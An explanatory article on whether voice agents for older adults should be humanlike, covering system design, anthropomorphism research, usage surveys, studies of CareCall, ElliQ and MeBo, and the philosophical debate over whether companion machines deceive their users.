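# Humanlike voice agents for older users: the case for and against

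## What makes a voice agent seem human, and how ageing bears on it

A voice agent is a computer system that holds a spoken exchange with its user. Smart speakers such as the Amazon Echo, Google Home and Apple HomePod brought voice agents into ordinary homes during the 2010s, mostly for timers, music and the weather. Companies have since added large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can reply fluently to almost anything. Amazon and Google began moving their speakers to these models in 2025, under the names Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, and anyone with a phone can talk aloud to ChatGPT or Gemini. A few products are aimed at older people. The best known is ElliQ, a tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics that reminds its owner about medicines and starts conversations unprompted. According to *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here*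 (Grover and Burt, 2026), older adults in thousands of American homes already use it.

Voice agents can now sound much like people, but designers, ethicists and gerontologists disagree about whether they should do so with older users. Some want the agent to be as humanlike as possible because they think this makes conversation easier and the company more convincing. Critics consider this deceptive and a poor substitute for human care. Others want an agent that is sociable and easy to talk to but plainly a machine. "Older" here means about 60 and over, though surveys set the threshold anywhere from 50 to 65.

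### One exchange, from microphone to reply

Suppose a woman of 80 says to the device on her kitchen counter, "I didn't sleep well again." In most products, three programs handle the sentence in turn. Speech recognition converts the sound to text. A language model generates a written reply from that text, the manufacturer's instructions and any notes the system keeps about her. Speech synthesis converts the reply to sound. Engineers call this chain a cascade. *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) says that most practical systems use this design, and *X-Talk* (2025) cites Google, Apple and Amazon as examples of its wide use.

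A cascade adds delay because each program waits for the one before it. *ChipChat* (2025) reports a total delay of about 880 milliseconds for an experimental cascade built for speed. Recognition took about 170 milliseconds. The longest stage, at about 390, was the wait for a pause long enough to count as the end of the speaker's turn. The language model then added 16 milliseconds, and the synthesiser, which needs the first five words of the reply before it can start, added about 300. *Conversation Coach* (2026) puts the usual delay in current systems at 700 to 1,000 milliseconds, which is slow by the standard of human conversation. A designer can shorten the wait for a pause, but the agent will then cut off anyone who stops to find a word.

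The cascade also loses the tone of voice. "I didn't sleep well again" may be a joke, a complaint or a sign of something worse, and the transcript is the same in each case. *C3* (2025), a bilingual test of spoken-dialogue models, treats this loss of intonation as the reason cascades do badly with ambiguous speech. A cascade can avoid the loss by adding separate programs that classify the speaker's emotion and the sounds in the room, as the X-Talk design does.

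Other models process speech directly, taking in and producing sound with no transcript in between. C3 counts OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model as the first of these that could both reply in fluent speech and analyse the speaker's emotion and intonation. Another, Moshi, can listen while it speaks, so the user can interrupt. In principle a direct model could respond to the weariness in the woman's voice as well as to her words, but *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that two such models retained information about the manner of speaking and failed to use it. The paper attributes this to training, not to the design itself. It also compared the models with cascades built on the same language models. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its cascade, while Qwen2-Audio behaved differently, but the cascades did better with background noise. Neither model powers the leading products of late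 2026, which may do better. Still, an agent can sound sympathetic when nothing in the system has registered how the user sounded.

### The cues a designer controls

*Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* notes, in a review of earlier work, that conversation is a strong social cue, perhaps the strongest a machine can give. Every voice agent is therefore partly humanlike from the start, and the designer decides how much more humanlike to make it.

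| Cue | What the designer decides |
|---|---|
| Voice quality | The apparent age, sex and accent of the voice, and whether it sounds recorded from life or synthetic |
| Intonation | Where the pitch rises and falls, and which words carry the stress |
| Timing | How fast the agent speaks, how long it waits before replying, whether the user can interrupt |
| The word "I" | Whether the agent refers to itself as "I", as "this device", or not at all |
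| Name | A human first name, an invented one, or the name of the product |
| Persona | A steady character and manner, such as dry humour |
| Expressed feeling | Whether the agent's words claim gladness, sorrow or worry |
| Memory | What the system stores from past conversations, and whether it brings this up unasked |

Some of what makes a voice agent seem human is how it says its words. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) argues that designers who wanted polite machines concentrated on "please" and "thank you" and neglected rhythm, pitch and speed, which carry much of the social meaning in speech. People tend to slow down when they are being polite, and the study examined whether synthetic voices do the same without explicit instruction.

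ElliQ has some humanlike cues but not others. It has no face, but it swivels, lights up and nods. In *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, published by AARP, the large American membership organisation for people over 50, one owner says that ElliQ asks how she slept and remembers that her cat is called Una. The persona is also deliberate. When Intuition Robotics put a language model into ElliQ 3, it used training and prompting to preserve the personality that owners already liked, according to The Robot Report.

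A voice agent can have some humanlike cues without the others. A company can build an agent that has a natural voice but never says "I", or one with a flat voice and a long memory. If an experimenter changes the voice, name and manner all at once, the results can't show which change affected the participants.

### Design is not the same as inference

Anthropomorphic design is the choice of such cues. Anthropomorphism occurs when a user attributes human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a paper on robots, makes this distinction in its title. The distinction is useful because either can occur without the other. For example, people plead with cars that will not start, though no one designed those cars to seem human.

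For *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter (2026) interviewed 13 older adults in a smart home simulated in virtual reality. Based on participants' accounts, they placed both Alexa, which is little more than a voice, and a robotic cat in a role they call the Pet, a source of company and comfort. They placed humanoid robots, which have far more human cues, in the role of Warden, which provides oversight without attachment. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are, but they do show that adding human features need not add affection.

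Human-likeness is how much an agent seems like a person to its user. It is distinct from sociability, which is how well the agent responds and keeps up a conversation. An agent may be sociable while seeming nothing like a person, and the proposal for a sociable agent that is obviously a machine depends on this distinction.

### Why people respond socially to machines

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers are machines. This theory is known as Computers Are Social Actors. In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon tested it by asking 56 students to rank twelve objects by their value for survival in a desert. Each student then exchanged typed remarks with a computer programmed to give a different ranking. The experimenters told half the students that they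 would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that they would be judged on their own work. Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more similar to the computer, rated its information as better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its suggestions, although it showed everyone the same text. Telling students that they and the computer were "the blue team" had no effect without the shared evaluation.

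On this account, the students behaved "as if" the computer merited human treatment, though they did not believe it was a person. In their 2000 review of the research programme, Nass and Moon held that the results could not be explained by anthropomorphism, which they defined as a sincere belief that the machine has human qualities.

The best-known experiment in the series has since failed to replicate. In 1994, two groups of ten students rated a computer tutor. Those who rated it on the tutor's own machine gave it 5.6 on average, while those who used a different machine gave it 4.5, as though the first group were being polite. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the same procedure with 132 people, whose mean age was 22.7, and both groups gave 5.7. Heyselaar's preferred explanation is that people respond socially to technology they are not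 yet used to. Heyselaar concedes that people may instead now assume all computers share data, and so were polite to both.

This is weaker evidence against the theory for voice agents than it may seem, because the computer had no voice, no name and no "I", and so lacked nearly every cue in the table above. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment in which 25 people used ChatGPT by text and by voice. They were more polite when speaking, and had a stronger impression that the system was conscious. But this response may not last, since *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites evidence that politeness towards AI declines over an interaction, and faster than politeness between people. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the original experiments used single sessions with simple machines that stored nothing about the user. They are weak evidence about a device that has accumulated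 two years of someone's conversation. Experiments on students also can't settle how people respond at 80. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, a person who first meets a talking machine at that age might respond more strongly than a grandchild who grew up with one, but that is a guess.

In *On seeing human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo use three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise at some times and not at others. People do it more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit the thing in front of them, and a warm voice with a first name would help with that. They also do it more when they want to understand and predict what the thing will do, as when someone explains an erratic device by saying it is in a mood. Finally, they do it more when they lack connection with other people, a factor the theory calls sociality motivation. Design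 acts most directly on the first factor, while sociality motivation comes largely from the user's own life.

Experiments support the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism, though few involve voice agents. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* summarises studies in which people who felt disconnected saw more thoughtfulness and sympathy in pets, and people made to feel lonely reported stronger belief in agents such as God and angels. Reminding people of their social connections reduced the tendency to anthropomorphise. A survey analysis in *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies in adults and early adolescents* found mixed results. Among 217 adults, the lonelier ones anthropomorphised somewhat more in the present, as predicted. But people with more social ties also scored higher overall, the reverse of what the theory implies,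 and older participants scored slightly lower than younger ones. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* also points to research that ties loneliness to distrust, withdrawal and greater alertness to social threat. Loneliness therefore does not guarantee that an older person will take to a voice companion.

The two theories also suggest different effects of being honest with users that the agent is a machine. If Nass and colleagues are right, a reminder should change little, because users already knew this and responded socially anyway. On Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's account, a reminder might do more, since it could make users think of what they know about machines instead of what they know about people.

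### What changes with age, and for whom

Hearing loss in later life usually begins with the high frequencies, which carry consonants such as "s" and "f". A fast or soft voice therefore takes effort to follow, however human it sounds. Many older speakers also need longer to find a word, so a system that treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn will answer too soon, even if it recognises every word correctly. Poor sight and unsteady hands, however, make speech more attractive than a screen. Fortune (2023) reported that Intuition Robotics trains its support staff to help customers with hearing trouble, tremors and blurred vision.

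Ordinary ageing slows the recall of names and recent events, but dementia can make a user forget a whole conversation, including the agent's disclosure that it is a machine. A user with dementia may also have no way to check whether the agent has stored something wrongly, an error that a healthy user could notice.

Bereavement and living alone can affect why older people seek contact. When a spouse dies, the survivor also loses a daily habit of talk. Loneliness is distress at having less or poorer company than one wants, while isolation is having few contacts. A widower with one visitor a week may therefore be content, and a woman in a crowded care home may be desperately lonely.

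"Older users" is therefore a poor category for most purposes. The owner of the cat called Una is 63 and a retired administrative assistant. Fortune reports that the average client of New York's state ageing office, which has supplied ElliQ to older residents, is a low-income woman of 83 with four to ten chronic conditions. A healthy 62-year-old may still be working, probably chose the device, and can unplug it or cancel the subscription. A 90-year-old with dementia may have an agent that a daughter or an agency installed, and may not understand what it records or remember that it is artificial. Findings about ease, trust or deception in one of these people are of very little use for understanding the other.

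Pemberton and colleagues observe that research on companion robots has concentrated on people with cognitive impairments such as dementia and paid less attention to people without them. Smart speaker studies have focused more on healthy older adults. *Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults* (Dino, Leinbach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of people aged 65 and over, and 15 of them sampled healthy older adults, most often in groups of 11 to 20. Most older people live outside institutions. Pemberton and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of older adults in care homes in Britain has fallen from 3.2% to 2.5%, while the population aged 65 and over grew from 9.2 million in 2011 to 12.7 million in 2022.

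### How many older people use these systems

The best recent figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. The table's percentages are of all adults in each age group.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
| Use one daily | 31 | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| Have a smart speaker | 33 | 41 | 36 | 24 |
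| Use a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 20 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Use a chatbot for companionship | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* shows that ChatGPT use among people aged 65 and over rose from 4% in 2023 to 19% in 2026, though Pew reworded its question in the last year. ChatGPT is the most common chatbot in this age group, followed by Gemini at 11% and Copilot and Meta AI at 10% each. Pew did not separate typed from spoken use.

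Surveys that start at age 50 give higher figures. In the University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging, which surveyed 2,883 people aged 50 to 97 in February 2025, 51% had used a voice assistant such as Alexa or Siri in the past year, and 12% had ever used spoken or typed AI for "social connection". The 12% is far above Pew's 1% for companionship, but the Michigan sample is younger, the question covered voice assistants, and respondents could reasonably have counted asking Alexa to phone a sister.

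The word "AI" causes similar trouble. In autumn 2025, AARP surveyed 3,838 adults online and found that 30% of those aged 50 and over used AI, up from 18% a year earlier. A few months later, AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026) reported that about eight in ten people in the same age range had used some form of AI. The second figure is probably so much higher because "some form of AI" covers so much. One respondent gave Netflix recommendations as an example.

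Online surveys also miss people who are not online. Six per cent of British adults have no internet access at home, according to figures from the regulator Ofcom reported by the broadband news site ISPreview (2026). Of those adults, 83% are 65 or older and two-thirds are over 75.

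## The case for making voice agents humanlike

Sesame, a San Francisco start-up building a spoken companion, treats naturalness as a goal in itself. In *Bringing the computer to life*, the company says, "We believe in a future where computers are lifelike," and calls a natural human voice the key to that future. It wants its companion to be an "ever-present brilliant friend". According to ISPR's *MASA presence* (2025), a digest of press coverage, Sesame is after "voice presence", the quality that makes spoken exchanges "feel real, understood, and valued". Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, appeals to biology with the claim that "Humans evolved for voice", but neither this argument nor Sesame's aims are specific to older people.

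Dor Skuler, who co-founded and runs Intuition Robotics, told Wessling (2025), in *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ's core strength, says Intuition Robotics*, that he came to the idea through elder care. After Skuler's grandmother died, the family hired a well-qualified caregiver for his grandfather, but the arrangement failed. A second caregiver with the same credentials got on with the family and did well. Skuler concluded that for a caregiver "utility is important, but not sufficient", and that a robot would have to "hold a conversation and understand my granddad's quirky sense of humor". His colleague Assaf Gad says in Pulse 2.0's interview *Intuition Robotics* that ElliQ, the company's robot, conveys empathy to "build a longlasting relationship, foster trust and drive behavior change".

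However, Skuler does not want ElliQ to pass for a person. His team gave it no human name, and it regularly reminds owners that it is an AI. He calls this the opposite of the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if people mistake it for a human. The strongest case for human-likeness is therefore for humanlike conversation, warmth and memory, which do not require fooling the user.

Researchers made a similar case before language models existed. In 2005 Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard defined relational agents as computer systems designed to build and maintain long-term social and emotional relationships with their users. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (Rahman, Nasri and colleagues, 2026) reviews later research, including findings that older adults who used such agents repeatedly at home described them as friends. Many early agents promoted exercise or helped people manage an illness,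 and the relationship was meant to keep people using them.

Supporters rely on four arguments, about ease, openness, company and choice. Each depends on different facts, so one can fail while the others stand.

### People already know how to talk

A woman of 80 has practised conversation all her life and touchscreens for perhaps ten years. She has to learn menus, icons and passwords, then relearn them after an update. If a machine can hold an ordinary conversation, she can use a skill she already has. Skuler made this argument when ElliQ was new. *The New Emotive AI Companion for Older Adults* (Skuler, 2017) lists "making technology accessible and intuitive" among the company's aims.

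Users of CareCall, a Korean service, need only a telephone. The internet company NAVER built it, and local governments use it to check on people who live alone. Once staff register someone, the system calls them once or twice a week for a two- or three-minute chat about meals, sleep and health. By March 2025, it had reached about 30,000 people through 140 institutions, according to *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*.

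The argument works only if the agent can understand users and respond at the right time. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that weaker voices and irregular pauses cause more recognition errors with older speakers. A humanlike voice encourages users to speak as they would to a person, and an agent that mishears or interrupts them can't handle that kind of speech.

The user also has to be able to tell what the agent can do. Unlike a menu, which lists its options, an open conversation suggests that the agent can help with anything. For *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (2023), Jo, Epstein and colleagues interviewed CareCall's users, its developers and the workers who monitored its calls. Users had asked CareCall to get their refrigerators repaired, sign them up for free lunches and find someone to go with them to the doctor. Welfare officers who read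 the logs could arrange the lunches in some districts, but the part-time monitors in Seoul could only pass the requests on.

Even if both conditions hold, the argument supports speech more clearly than it supports humanlike speech, because a plainly synthetic voice with good timing would also spare users the menus. To find out what human-likeness adds, researchers have to vary how the agent speaks, as they do in tests of interruptions and short listening signals.

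### Warmth and memory encourage use and openness

People go back to those who are kind to them and remember what they said, and they tell those people more about themselves. If the same holds for machines, people will use a warm agent with a good memory more than a cold one and tell it more, so it can help them better.

CareCall had no memory of earlier conversations when Jo and colleagues did the interviews for their 2023 study, and users complained. One had mentioned a backache and expected CareCall to ask about it the next time, but it "acted as if we had never talked about that". Monitors were uncomfortable hearing recordings in which it kept asking people who could barely walk whether they had exercised. Users still responded well to warm remarks. When a 54-year-old man said that he was drawing, CareCall replied that it wanted to learn to draw too, and he "really liked it".

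NAVER added long-term memory in 2022. After each call, a language model now summarises anything notable about the user's health, meals, sleep, pets and regular outings. The system updates these notes, for instance by deleting a leg complaint once treatment has ended, and gives them to the model for the next call. *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compared 66 people who had the new version with 81 who had the old one, all of them middle-aged or older and living alone. The researchers coded a total of 1,252 calls, all from the participants' first ten weeks.

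| Remarks per 100 calls | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Details about a health problem | 59 | 27 |
| Details about medical treatment | 32 | 14 |
| Thanks or appreciation | 88 | 50 |
| Details about physical activity | 12 | 22 |
| Treating the chatbot as a person | 10 | 9 |

Nine users aged 61 to 81 talked in interviews about their calls with CareCall. A man of 76 recalled giving yes-or-no answers until it began asking about his pills and his doctor. A woman of 81 was moved that it had remembered her toothache: "Even your family can't remember everything, can they?"

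The comparison probably overstates the effect of memory. The two groups came from different districts, and people were not assigned to them at random. The researchers also dropped 27 people from the memory group because CareCall had never referred back to an earlier call with them, but made no equivalent exclusion in the other group. Since such references depend on what the user talks about, the people they dropped may well have been the least talkative. NAVER had also trained the new version on extra example conversations that prioritized health, so it may have asked about health more often. Within the memory group, each additional reference to an earlier call was associated with 7.7% more details per call. This is better evidence, although the number of references also grows with every week of use.

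The table shows that users thanked the chatbot far more when it had memory, but they did not make significantly more remarks that treated it as a person. An agent may not need to seem human to get the benefit of remembering.

Memory can also make people more guarded. *The Impact of Memorization Capability on User's Privacy Disclosure Behavior* (Yang, 2025) compared healthcare chatbots with and without a memory in a quasi-experiment with 84 people. Those whose chatbot had a memory were less willing to disclose private data, mainly because they saw more risk in doing so. CareCall's users had come to the service through public officers who already looked after them, which may have made them less wary. It also meant that someone could follow up when they mentioned skipped meals or a hospital stay, and users benefit from disclosing such things only if the information is used to help them.

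### MeBo, a memory tool that became a companion

Rahman and colleagues set out to build Memory Box, a tool that would prompt older people for memories and store them. In individual 90-minute video sessions, they showed storyboards of it to 11 Americans aged 63 to 78 and asked them to sort cards and make wish lists. The participants cared less about storage than about how it would listen. One imagined it as "like having a little friend sitting there". They preferred a friend, a sibling or a calm companion to anything clinical, and they expected it to know them better over time. The researchers changed the design accordingly and renamed it MeBo.

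In one of the exercises, participants chose a personality and a social role for the system from a set of cards. Because the researchers had already raised the possibility of a companion, it would be too strong to say that older people asked for one unprompted. One participant also found it "almost sad talking to a box".

The finished MeBo runs in a web browser and talks aloud, with a choice of four characters and four voices. It returns to unfinished topics from earlier sessions, starting with worries. If a user who mentioned a sore knee last week brings up the beach today, MeBo gives the knee priority over older beach stories. A separate screen shows everything it has stored and distinguishes what the user told it from what it inferred. The user can correct or delete any entry.

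Twenty other Americans, aged 66 to 78, then tried MeBo in one 90-minute video session each. Because MeBo needed past events to recall, they played a fictional 65-year-old, Alex Mitchell. Eight cards took them through roughly a year of Alex's life with MeBo. The researchers had already loaded the system with Alex's family details, a garden photograph and a wedding song, and participants added memories of their own as they went.

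Participants found MeBo very easy to use, giving it an average score of 87.75 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. They also answered questions about mood and company just before and after using it.

| Measure (range of scale) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mood (10–50) | 39.80 | 42.50 |
| Negative mood (10–50) | 11.85 | 10.55 |
| Feeling of connection at that moment (1–7) | 6.20 | 6.45 |
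| Loneliness (3–9) | 4.35 | 4.20 |

The changes in mood and connection were statistically significant, but the change in loneliness was not. Some participants enjoyed MeBo without wanting to own one. When asked whether they intended to use it, seven people gave the top score and seven gave a score at or below the midpoint. Participants also did not mistake it for a human being. One called it a "talking dog", and another found it comfortable although "it didn't quite feel like a person".

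The study had no control group, so it can't show that MeBo caused the improvement. Spending an hour recalling childhood and old songs might cheer people up even if they talked to a relative or wrote in a notebook instead. A human facilitator was also on the video call throughout, which could account for some of the added connection. The study didn't test a plainer version with the same memory and questions, so it can't show whether a humanlike manner helped.

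A single session also provides little evidence about lasting effects. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that few studies of AI for mental health follow up with participants, and that those that do have seen earlier gains shrink or disappear. Loneliness in particular is unlikely to change in one session, and these participants were already well connected by their own account and had little loneliness to reduce.

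Participants worried about the same memory that made MeBo feel familiar. Some feared that a company would sell what they had confided or use it to manipulate them, and one compared this to mentioning something to a friend at dinner and seeing advertisements for it that night. Another had never told her daughters about parts of her life and did not want MeBo to tell them. A third liked the idea of leaving his stories to his daughter, but regarded the raw conversations as "the rough draft of me" and wanted to polish them first. Most valued being able to change what MeBo stored. However, they were all judging a record that was mostly Alex's. Someone who had confided in the system for a real year might feel more protective of their record, or might have stopped checking it.

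### Company when no person is there

When the researchers asked who MeBo was for, a few participants named people without friends or family. Some older people go days without a conversation, and relatives and public services will not fill all those hours. The argument is that a machine can, and that poor company is better than none. The host of the podcast The Deep View finds AI companionship disturbing, but after conversations with Skuler asked whether the illusion is "good enough in instances where the alternative is worse".

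South Korea has a law on preventing "lonely deaths", and CareCall grew out of concern about them. Its users often make the case for it in terms of loneliness too. "It's nice to have someone to talk to, even though it's a machine," said one participant in the 2023 study, which covered people in their fifties and sixties who rarely missed a call. In the later study, the 76-year-old man who had at first answered yes or no was putting off his errands on Tuesdays so he would be home when CareCall rang.

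The argument assumes that the alternative to a voice agent is silence. But most of CareCall's users in Seoul already received regular calls from public officers, and the automated calls were added to these. One man was so afraid of dying alone that he had signed up for calls from a welfare centre, a health centre and a church. Human company by telephone can also be provided on a large scale. In *Experiences, perceptions and utilization of CareLine*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a line in Singapore that people staff around the clock for older residents living alone. It served 9,512 users and logged 318,950 calls in a little over seven years.

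A city with a fixed budget can reach more people, or reach them more often, with a machine than with human callers. The Seoul pilot employed 14 part-time monitors for 301 people, and one of them doubted that she could have phoned her 26 people twice a week herself. This is a good argument, but it concerns how much a city is willing to spend, because often no person is available only because nobody has paid for one.

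The argument also depends on the machine's company doing some good, which researchers have tested with ElliQ and with Hyodol, a Korean talking doll. The good must also come from human-likeness, and some CareCall users' experiences give reason to doubt that it does. One man with depression found calls from friends a strain because they might suggest dinner and he would have to refuse. Another user felt sorry for the health officer who had to call at weekends. A third was sometimes more comfortable with the AI "because it's not a human and doesn't have feelings". These users liked the company partly because they felt no obligation to it, and a more convincing imitation of a person could make them feel obliged again.

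CareCall's developers had to make it less humanlike in one respect. Its language model had learned from human writing, so when users had no weekend plans, it invited them to go hiking or sing karaoke. The developers trained it to stop because it could not follow through on these invitations.

### The argument from choice

The last argument is that competent adults are entitled to decide whom and what they live with, whether or not humanlike agents do them any measurable good. If a woman of 75 knows that her companion is a machine and likes it to be funny and affectionate, nobody is deceiving her about what it is, and she is not harming anyone else. Refusing her the product for what others take to be her own good is paternalistic. It is worse to refuse it because of her age when her grandson can have the same thing on his phone.

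Intuition Robotics comes close to this position in its code of ethics, which promises that "the wishes of the user guide all interactions and decision making". *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces and analyses the code, describing it as limiting anthropomorphism without rejecting it. Skuler and another company employee are among the paper's authors, so this is partly the company's own account. If a relative proposes a goal, such as more exercise, ElliQ must get the owner's agreement before promoting it.

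A choice of this kind deserves respect only if the user makes it freely, understands what she is choosing, and can give it up later without great distress. Public officers recommended CareCall to its users, who then consented, but a person who relies on those officers for other help may not feel entirely free to say no.

The argument from choice supports offering a humanlike agent, but not making every agent humanlike, because a company that sells only a chatty companion makes the decision for its customers, as a ban would. According to Skuler, ElliQ starts about 60% of its exchanges, whereas one of the people who helped design MeBo never wanted the device to approach them. MeBo's testers gave their highest rating to the feature that let them pick its character. But older people can also be paternalistic about one another. One tester thought that "senior citizens" might find so many options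 confusing and would do better with presets, and worried that lonely women would be unable to tell the machine from a live person.

The argument from freedom of choice is weakest for people with dementia, to whom at least one Korean city has offered CareCall. A woman who chose a companion while she was well may have a claim to keep it. But if her son installed it after she had stopped understanding what it was, the choice was his, and her freedom can't justify it.

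## The case against: deception, replaced care and commercial pressure

Critics of machine companions set out their main objections long before language models could hold a conversation. They were writing about robots, such as mechanical nurses and furry toy seals, few of which spoke. Their arguments about the appearance of caring apply well to voice agents, while those about lifting, washing and cleaning apply less well.

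Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, wrote one of the earliest full statements. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, argue that it is unethical to substitute machines for real company. Their argument about deception runs roughly like this:

1. People feel cared for by a machine only if they believe, consciously or not, that it cares about them.
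2. No machine does care, so the belief is false.
3. People want to be cared for, not merely to believe that they are, so the false belief does not give them what they want.
4. Anyone who sets out to create such a belief, even to make someone happy, treats that person as an object to manipulate.

They argue that machines can't care because caring depends on shared frailty. A friend's suffering can move us to tears because we too fall ill and die, and a machine that does neither can't respond in that way. They accept that there would be nothing wrong with having robots as friends if robots ever came to feel real affection.

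They also wrote that no robot of the time could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. That no longer holds for talking machines, since CareCall's users kept up their conversations for weeks. Robert Sparrow's later paper *Robots in aged care* concedes that any particular pessimistic forecast about robots may prove wrong, and bases its case on people's objective welfare instead of their happiness. Better conversation doesn't answer the deception argument, because a more convincing imitation of concern makes users more likely to believe the concern is real.

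### Does comfort require a false belief?

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, has studied people's attachment to machines for decades. In *Diary*, Turkle (2006) describes a woman in a nursing home near Boston whose son had broken off contact with her. While holding Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch and voices, the woman came to believe that it was depressed as well. She stroked it and told it, "Yes, you're sad, aren't you." Turkle comments that Paro "understood nothing".

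Turkle traces the deceit in chatbots to their use of the first person, which she calls "the original sin of chatbots" in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (Laine Perfas, 2026). She says a user may have a wonderful conversation, but there is "nobody there who cares about you."

The woman with Paro fits the Sparrows' argument, but it is less clear that two men in Turkle's nursing-home research do. Jonathan, aged 74, said he would rather discuss his problems with a robot than with a person because "The robot wouldn't criticise me." His reason was a true belief about the machine. Andy, also 74, liked waking up to the face of a robotic baby doll because it felt "like somebody is watching over me". He may have falsely believed that the doll was watching over him, or he may only have been making a comparison.

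Amanda and Noel Sharkey, computer scientists at Sheffield, share many of the Sparrows' worries but think the Sparrows oversimplify deception. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, suggest that older people may willingly suspend disbelief, as readers of fiction do. They cite research in which children still saw two MIT robots as possible friends after researchers had shown the children the machinery. They also point to benefits that don't depend on illusion. An 84-year-old man talked much more to his children after he received AIBO, Sony's robotic dog, because it gave the family something to talk about.

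Sparrow and Sparrow answer the comparison with fiction by counting unconscious and "preconscious" reactions as delusions, so a woman who says she knows that her companion is a machine may still be deluded. But this makes their first premise almost impossible to refute, and it would also count anyone who cries at a film as deluded. The philosopher Tamar Gendler uses the word "alief" for an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes, such as fear when standing on a glass floor they know is solid. If a kind voice comforts people in the same way, its users are no more deluded than someone who feels that fear.

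In a footnote, Sparrow and Sparrow admit that people might enjoy a robot without being deluded about it. They compare this to enjoying an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for human contact. But that kind of pleasure may matter a lot to someone who rarely leaves the house.

The comparison with fiction is weak because a voice agent, unlike a novel, can use a listener's name, ask about her knee and reply to her. Turkle once thought that people used ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed text, in a spirit of "as if", and that it was about as threatening as an interactive diary. By 2006 she thought that very little about people's relationships with newer machines was "as if". *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026), an essay on Turkle's new book of the same name, quotes her current argument that someone who names a car is projecting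 personhood onto it, whereas chatbots "demand to be treated as sentient and caring".

Unlike a car, an agent that says "I was worried about you" claims to have feelings. The listener can still treat this as fiction, but she has no stage or curtain to remind her, as a theatre audience does. She has to remind herself every day, possibly alone, and some people with dementia won't be able to.

The disagreement is partly about which false belief matters. The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper count a robot as deceptive only if its makers intend people to mistake it for a real human or animal. By that standard, Paro deceives almost nobody, and neither does ElliQ, which regularly reminds users that it is an AI. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reply that deception needs no intention. Birds avoid the edible viceroy butterfly because its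 markings resemble those of the inedible monarch, though the butterfly intends nothing. Similarly, a person who thinks a robot cares about her has been deceived even if nobody meant her to think so.

The Sharkeys have the stronger argument here. A woman can know that the device on her counter is a machine and still think it is fond of her. But their argument shows only that this kind of deception is possible. It can't show how many older users hold the belief, or whether those who do are the ones who benefit.

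### Deceiving people for their own good

Sparrow and Sparrow argue that a user is no better off for believing that her agent is fond of her, even if the belief makes her happier. They borrow the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that offers a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people would refuse to exchange their real lives for it, which suggests that they want some things to actually be true, not just feel true.

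Nozick's example involves giving up a whole life, while a voice agent may take up twenty minutes of the day. Someone who would refuse his machine might happily accept a little flattery from an agent. The example does show, more narrowly, that an older user can be pleased with an agent without getting what she wants. If she wants somebody to care whether she slept, the agent has not given her that.

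Sharkey and Sharkey would judge a deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, whatever its maker intended. They accept that some deceptions help people, citing the philosopher Sissela Bok's examples of placebos, white lies and the lies people once told the dying. The last example shows the danger of judging deception by its effects, since those who lied to dying patients usually thought they were being kind, yet the practice is now uncommon. Sorell and Draper object to deception in robotics only when it serves the deceiver's interests, but that standard would allow a well-meaning daughter to deceive her mother about almost anything.

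A more useful question is whether the person would have agreed in advance. *Granny and the robots* describes a smart home built for a man with dementia. If he went near the front door at night, the system played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, it alerted the staff. He may well have thought she was there, but the voice was hers and she did want him to go back to bed. The system also lit his way to the toilet, and with all of it in place he slept better and was incontinent less often. Many people would agree in advance to such an arrangement for themselves.

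Family carers have imagined similar uses, some more troubling. Singh and Martin-Hammond (2026) ran eight design workshops between January and April 2024 for *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*. The participants were three Americans aged 75 to 85 who received care from relatives, and six family carers, four of whom also considered themselves older adults. The two groups met separately, four times each. Participants described their experience of care, invented voice assistants that might help, and then criticised these ideas for problems with privacy, trust, fairness and autonomy.

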